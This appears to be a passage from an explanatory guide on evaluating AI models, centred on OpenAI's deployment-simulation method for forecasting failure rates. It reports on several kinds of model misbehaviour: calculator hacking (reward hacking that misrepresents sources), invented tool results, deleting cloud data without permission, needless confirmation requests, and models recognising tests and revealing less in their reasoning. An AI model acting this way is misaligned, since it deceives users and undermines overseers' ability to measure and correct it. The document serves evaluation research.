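Testing on past failures also makes later versions look better than they are. Suppose the shop collects 100 conversations in which the assistant failed. The current version scores zero on them because the shop chose only failures. If each failure has a 50% chance of recurring, rerunning the same version unchanged would give a pass rate of about 50%. A competing model gets a similar advantage, since the cases weren't chosen for being hard for that model. The shop should rerun the old version alongside the new one, and include cases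 that it chose without knowing how either version would do.

Zapier's tests had the opposite bias. Many came from runs by its existing model and required the same next step that model had taken. Models that Wilinski and Balocco considered stronger scored worse, apparently because they took other valid steps. Checking the final state of the order avoids this problem, but the shop still has to check steps its policy requires, such as getting the customer's confirmation.

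A suite can be one-sided in another way if every test penalizes a wrong cancellation, because an assistant that never cancels anything will pass them all. Anthropic faced this problem when it tested web search in Claude. A suite of only questions that required a search could have produced a model that searched for almost everything, so the team added questions that the model should answer from its own knowledge.

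As the shop repairs old faults, its score on the suite will approach 100%. The suite then protects against those faults returning but reveals little about new ones. Zapier was experimenting with a second set of tasks that were still difficult for its agents, such as completing 200 tool calls in a row. Estimating how often live conversations fail requires a random sample of current traffic, which neither set provides.

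### Privacy limits

Someone usually has to read the conversation to confirm a failure, and customers may not want that. Anthropic's privacy controls limit when its engineers can see conversations with Claude, especially those that users have not reported. The company acknowledges that these limits made the 2025 faults harder to identify and reproduce.

An automated judge can assess conversations without staff reading them. But if the shop's staff could read only the conversations that customers reported, they could not label the random sample needed to estimate how many faults the judge misses. Reported conversations would also overrepresent faults that customers can recognise. A customer who is falsely promised a refund, for example, may be happy with the reply and not report it.

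Asking at the right moment can produce more reports. As soon as a run finishes, Zapier asks users whether it did what they expected, and Wilinski and Balocco report that this brought in noticeably more feedback, though they give no figures. Wang and colleagues propose that companies give researchers anonymised or synthetic user profiles, which would make offline tests more realistic without exposing anyone's conversations. However, such profiles could not reveal a new kind of live failure.

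### Acting on the results

A team may have a correct measurement and still not know what to change. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who work on products built with language models, 17 of whom described this difficulty. One team had tested a chatbot with a user who found it patronising. Her comment was useful, but the team could not tell from it whether to change the chatbot's tone, reply length or persona. In another team, nobody would say what they would do about a groundedness score of 0.5, or whether a bad score would ever lead them to withdraw the product.

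The interviewees came from professional networks, social media and conferences, so the study can't show how common the problem is across the industry. It does show why a score is hard to act on. A bad answer can come from the prompt, the search settings, the model or a combination of them, and the score is the same in each case. One person also told van der Maden and colleagues that coworkers had released products with known faults because the results came too late to change anything.

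The shop can avoid some of this by deciding in advance what it will do at each failure rate, and by using offline tests to find the cause of a live failure. Suppose the share of grounded answers falls from 95% to 90% in a week. The shop can take 100 of the ungrounded answers and rerun those conversations with last week's prompt, then last week's search settings, then last week's model, changing one thing at a time. It should also rerun them unchanged, because some failures will disappear by chance.

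## Predicting deployment failures by replaying past conversations

The shop can rerun last week's failures to help find their cause. It can also rerun a random sample of ordinary conversations with an unreleased version to forecast how often that version will fail. OpenAI published a method for this, called deployment simulation, in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes the method and tests it on releases in the GPT-5 series.

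### The method in five steps

Suppose the shop is about to replace the model behind its assistant. It would work like this:

1. Choose recent customer messages at random and keep everything that came before each one in its conversation. Discard the old assistant's reply and everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has been tracking.
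4. Write a grader, an LLM judge with a fixed prompt, for each kind of failure. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on the new model's live replies and compare the two rates.

One sampled conversation might end where the customer asks to cancel her kettle order. The old assistant cancelled her toaster order instead. The new model gets the same request and sees the same two open orders, but may choose correctly.

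The fifth step tests the forecast directly against the live failure rate. If the shop forecasts 20 bad replies per 100,000 and then finds 40, its forecast was wrong by a factor of two. Williams and colleagues measure errors this way, always dividing the larger rate by the smaller. Live traffic can't disprove a score of 90% on a set of difficult cases, because that score doesn't predict any particular live failure rate.

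### The test on four releases

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

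The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team filed forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved its software and filed new forecasts on 20 April, so the final forecasts were not made entirely before release, although nobody on the team had looked at the live results by then.

The simplest test of the simulation is whether it correctly predicts that a failure will become more or less common. OpenAI already had a set of difficult prompts for making this prediction, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, but it covers only disallowed content. In that area, failure rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all categories, the simulation correctly predicted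 the direction of about 84% of changes this large.

Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so these prompts predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation would have been right nine times out of ten and the difficult prompts seven times out of ten, making the simulation's lead much smaller.

The forecast rates were also fairly close to the live rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases. For a live rate of 10 per 100,000 replies, that would mean a forecast of about 7 or 15.

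### No overall gain over the previous rate

Forecasting that nothing will change takes even less work. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but the simulation's average score was slightly worse. The score measured the probability each forecast assigned to the number of failures that the graders later counted. The table lists three of the simulation's better forecasts, followed by three of its worst.

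| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
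| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The average depends heavily on three categories. Without the last two rows, the simulation would have had the better average, but almost entirely because its forecast for tool results was excellent. On the other 17 categories together, the two methods performed nearly the same.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation predicted better than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. Selecting the categories that changed favours the simulation, because it guarantees that the previous rate was off by at least that factor. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

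The team also converted the difficult prompts' results into rates, using the relationship between scores and live rates for earlier models. The simulation did better than these converted rates in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But the team had corrected an error in the conversion after seeing the live results, so it does not treat this as confirmation. The forecasts filed before the release did not clearly beat either alternative.

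### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. For example, if a user asks for the price of a £42 kettle in dollars, the model might type the multiplication into the browser and present the answer as something it looked up. The answer may be correct, but the model has misled the user about its source. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its training rewards behaviour.

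The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later simulated that release using conversations with GPT-5, and their automated search found the behaviour. Replay can therefore reveal a failure that the old model never showed. This is limited evidence that the search would find other failures, because the behaviour was fairly common and was the only significant new form of misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT across these releases.

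For GPT-5.4, the simulation underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. The forecast suggested that the problem had nearly disappeared, when it had more than tripled. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports no calculator hacking in the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release. OpenAI had changed its software by then, but given the earlier error, a forecast of zero should still be checked against live traffic.

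The team also searched about 700,000 live GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kinds of misalignment. It concludes that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, a rate that would produce about 20 cases in the sample. The conclusion assumes that the search never overlooks a behaviour that appears at least ten times, and finding calculator hacking once doesn't establish that.

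### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the replay software and its tools differ from the live service. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If r(A→B) is the failure rate when model A replies to conversations from model B, then

forecast ÷ live rate = [r(5.4→5.2) ÷ r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) ÷ live rate].

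The first bracket is the input error, since only the source of the conversations changes. The second is the environment error, and the two can cancel. If the old conversations raised the failure rate by half and the replay software lowered it by a third, the errors would multiply to 1.5 × 2/3 = 1 and the forecast would look perfect.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. Calculator hacking requires a browser tool, so it could plausibly be sensitive to such differences.

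Input error can still matter. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks. The team suggests replaying the most recent conversations. A replay of the shop's November conversations would contain too few gift returns to forecast December well.

The published checks have a gap after GPT-5.4 because OpenAI changed its simulation software before it could fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with live results. Instead, it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and found median errors of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This test measures the environment error but not the input error. The shop could avoid the gap by rerunning the old forecast with the new software.

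### Whether the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer. To measure how recognisable each kind of test was, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts and asked whether they came from real use. It labelled 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in every group of conventional tests. It often recognised the conventional tests by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py.

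The model's written reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment in 0.018% of live conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of conventional alignment tests, depending on the group. The rate in replayed conversations was within 2.6 times the live rate.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 tasks that staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced that traffic, so its lower rate may partly reflect differences between models rather than an unrealistic replay.

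Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in these tasks, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Among tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra received 57% fewer, so stated awareness of being tested does not seem to explain its better result. But OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did, so Astra might recognise some tests without mentioning them.

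### Simulated tools

Tool calls are the hardest part to replay because they must not reach real systems. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model write the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's staff, since a single coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls.

To test realism, they showed a third model the real and simulated versions of the same task and asked it to choose the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated version half the time. With a basic simulator it did so 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator had:

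- the original conversation, including its tool results
- a copy of the code from that time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

The original tool results help less when the new model acts differently from the original one. In tests of newer models, the judge chose the simulated version less often, 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra. The judge was also a newer model, so the lower rates may not mean that the simulations got worse.

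Realistic tool results can still be wrong, so it also matters whether failure rates in the simulation match those in real use. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its failure rates were close to those in the real tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted a rise in serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, and OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when it monitored staff use of the model. But some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was an easier test than forecasting from the old model's traffic alone.

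### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

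Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the rate in live use. But they found much larger errors for six categories related to agents' work, such as false claims about tools. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so the sample contained little agents' work.

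Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. In the main study, the average error for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 2.5 with the reasoning visible to the grader and 3.1 with it hidden, but this difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They acknowledge that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. Changing the judge to o3 hardly altered the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so both judges could share the same bias.

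### What agreement proves

If the forecast matches the live rate, the graders flagged similar shares of replies before and after the release. Those shares may still differ from the true failure rate. If the shop's grader cannot detect a missing condition, as in the reply about the opened headphones, it will flag no such failures in the replay or in live traffic, and the forecast will still look accurate.

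False alarms can hide a forecasting error too. If the live defect rate were 2% instead of the 1% in the replay, the shop's evaluator would flag only about a fifth more conversations, so the forecast would seem nearly right. The shop needs human labels to correct both rates.

The graders are given only one new reply, so they also miss failures that become clear later. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The assistant wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user then reported losing all their data. A replay would end with the code, before anyone ran it.

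A new model may also change what users write next. Comparing GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's conversations captures some of this effect, because GPT-5.4's conversations include users' responses to its earlier replies. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but a larger change in what a model can do might affect users more.

The main study covered only people who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts and API traffic. The shop's assistant would probably use the API, so the shop would need its own replay. The forecasts in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) cover the model alone, so OpenAI expects fewer bad replies in ChatGPT, where other safeguards also operate.

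Replay is also poorly suited to rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If the shop replayed 10,000 conversations, there would be only about a 5% chance that any was about an electric shock, so the shop would still need its written tests for such conversations.
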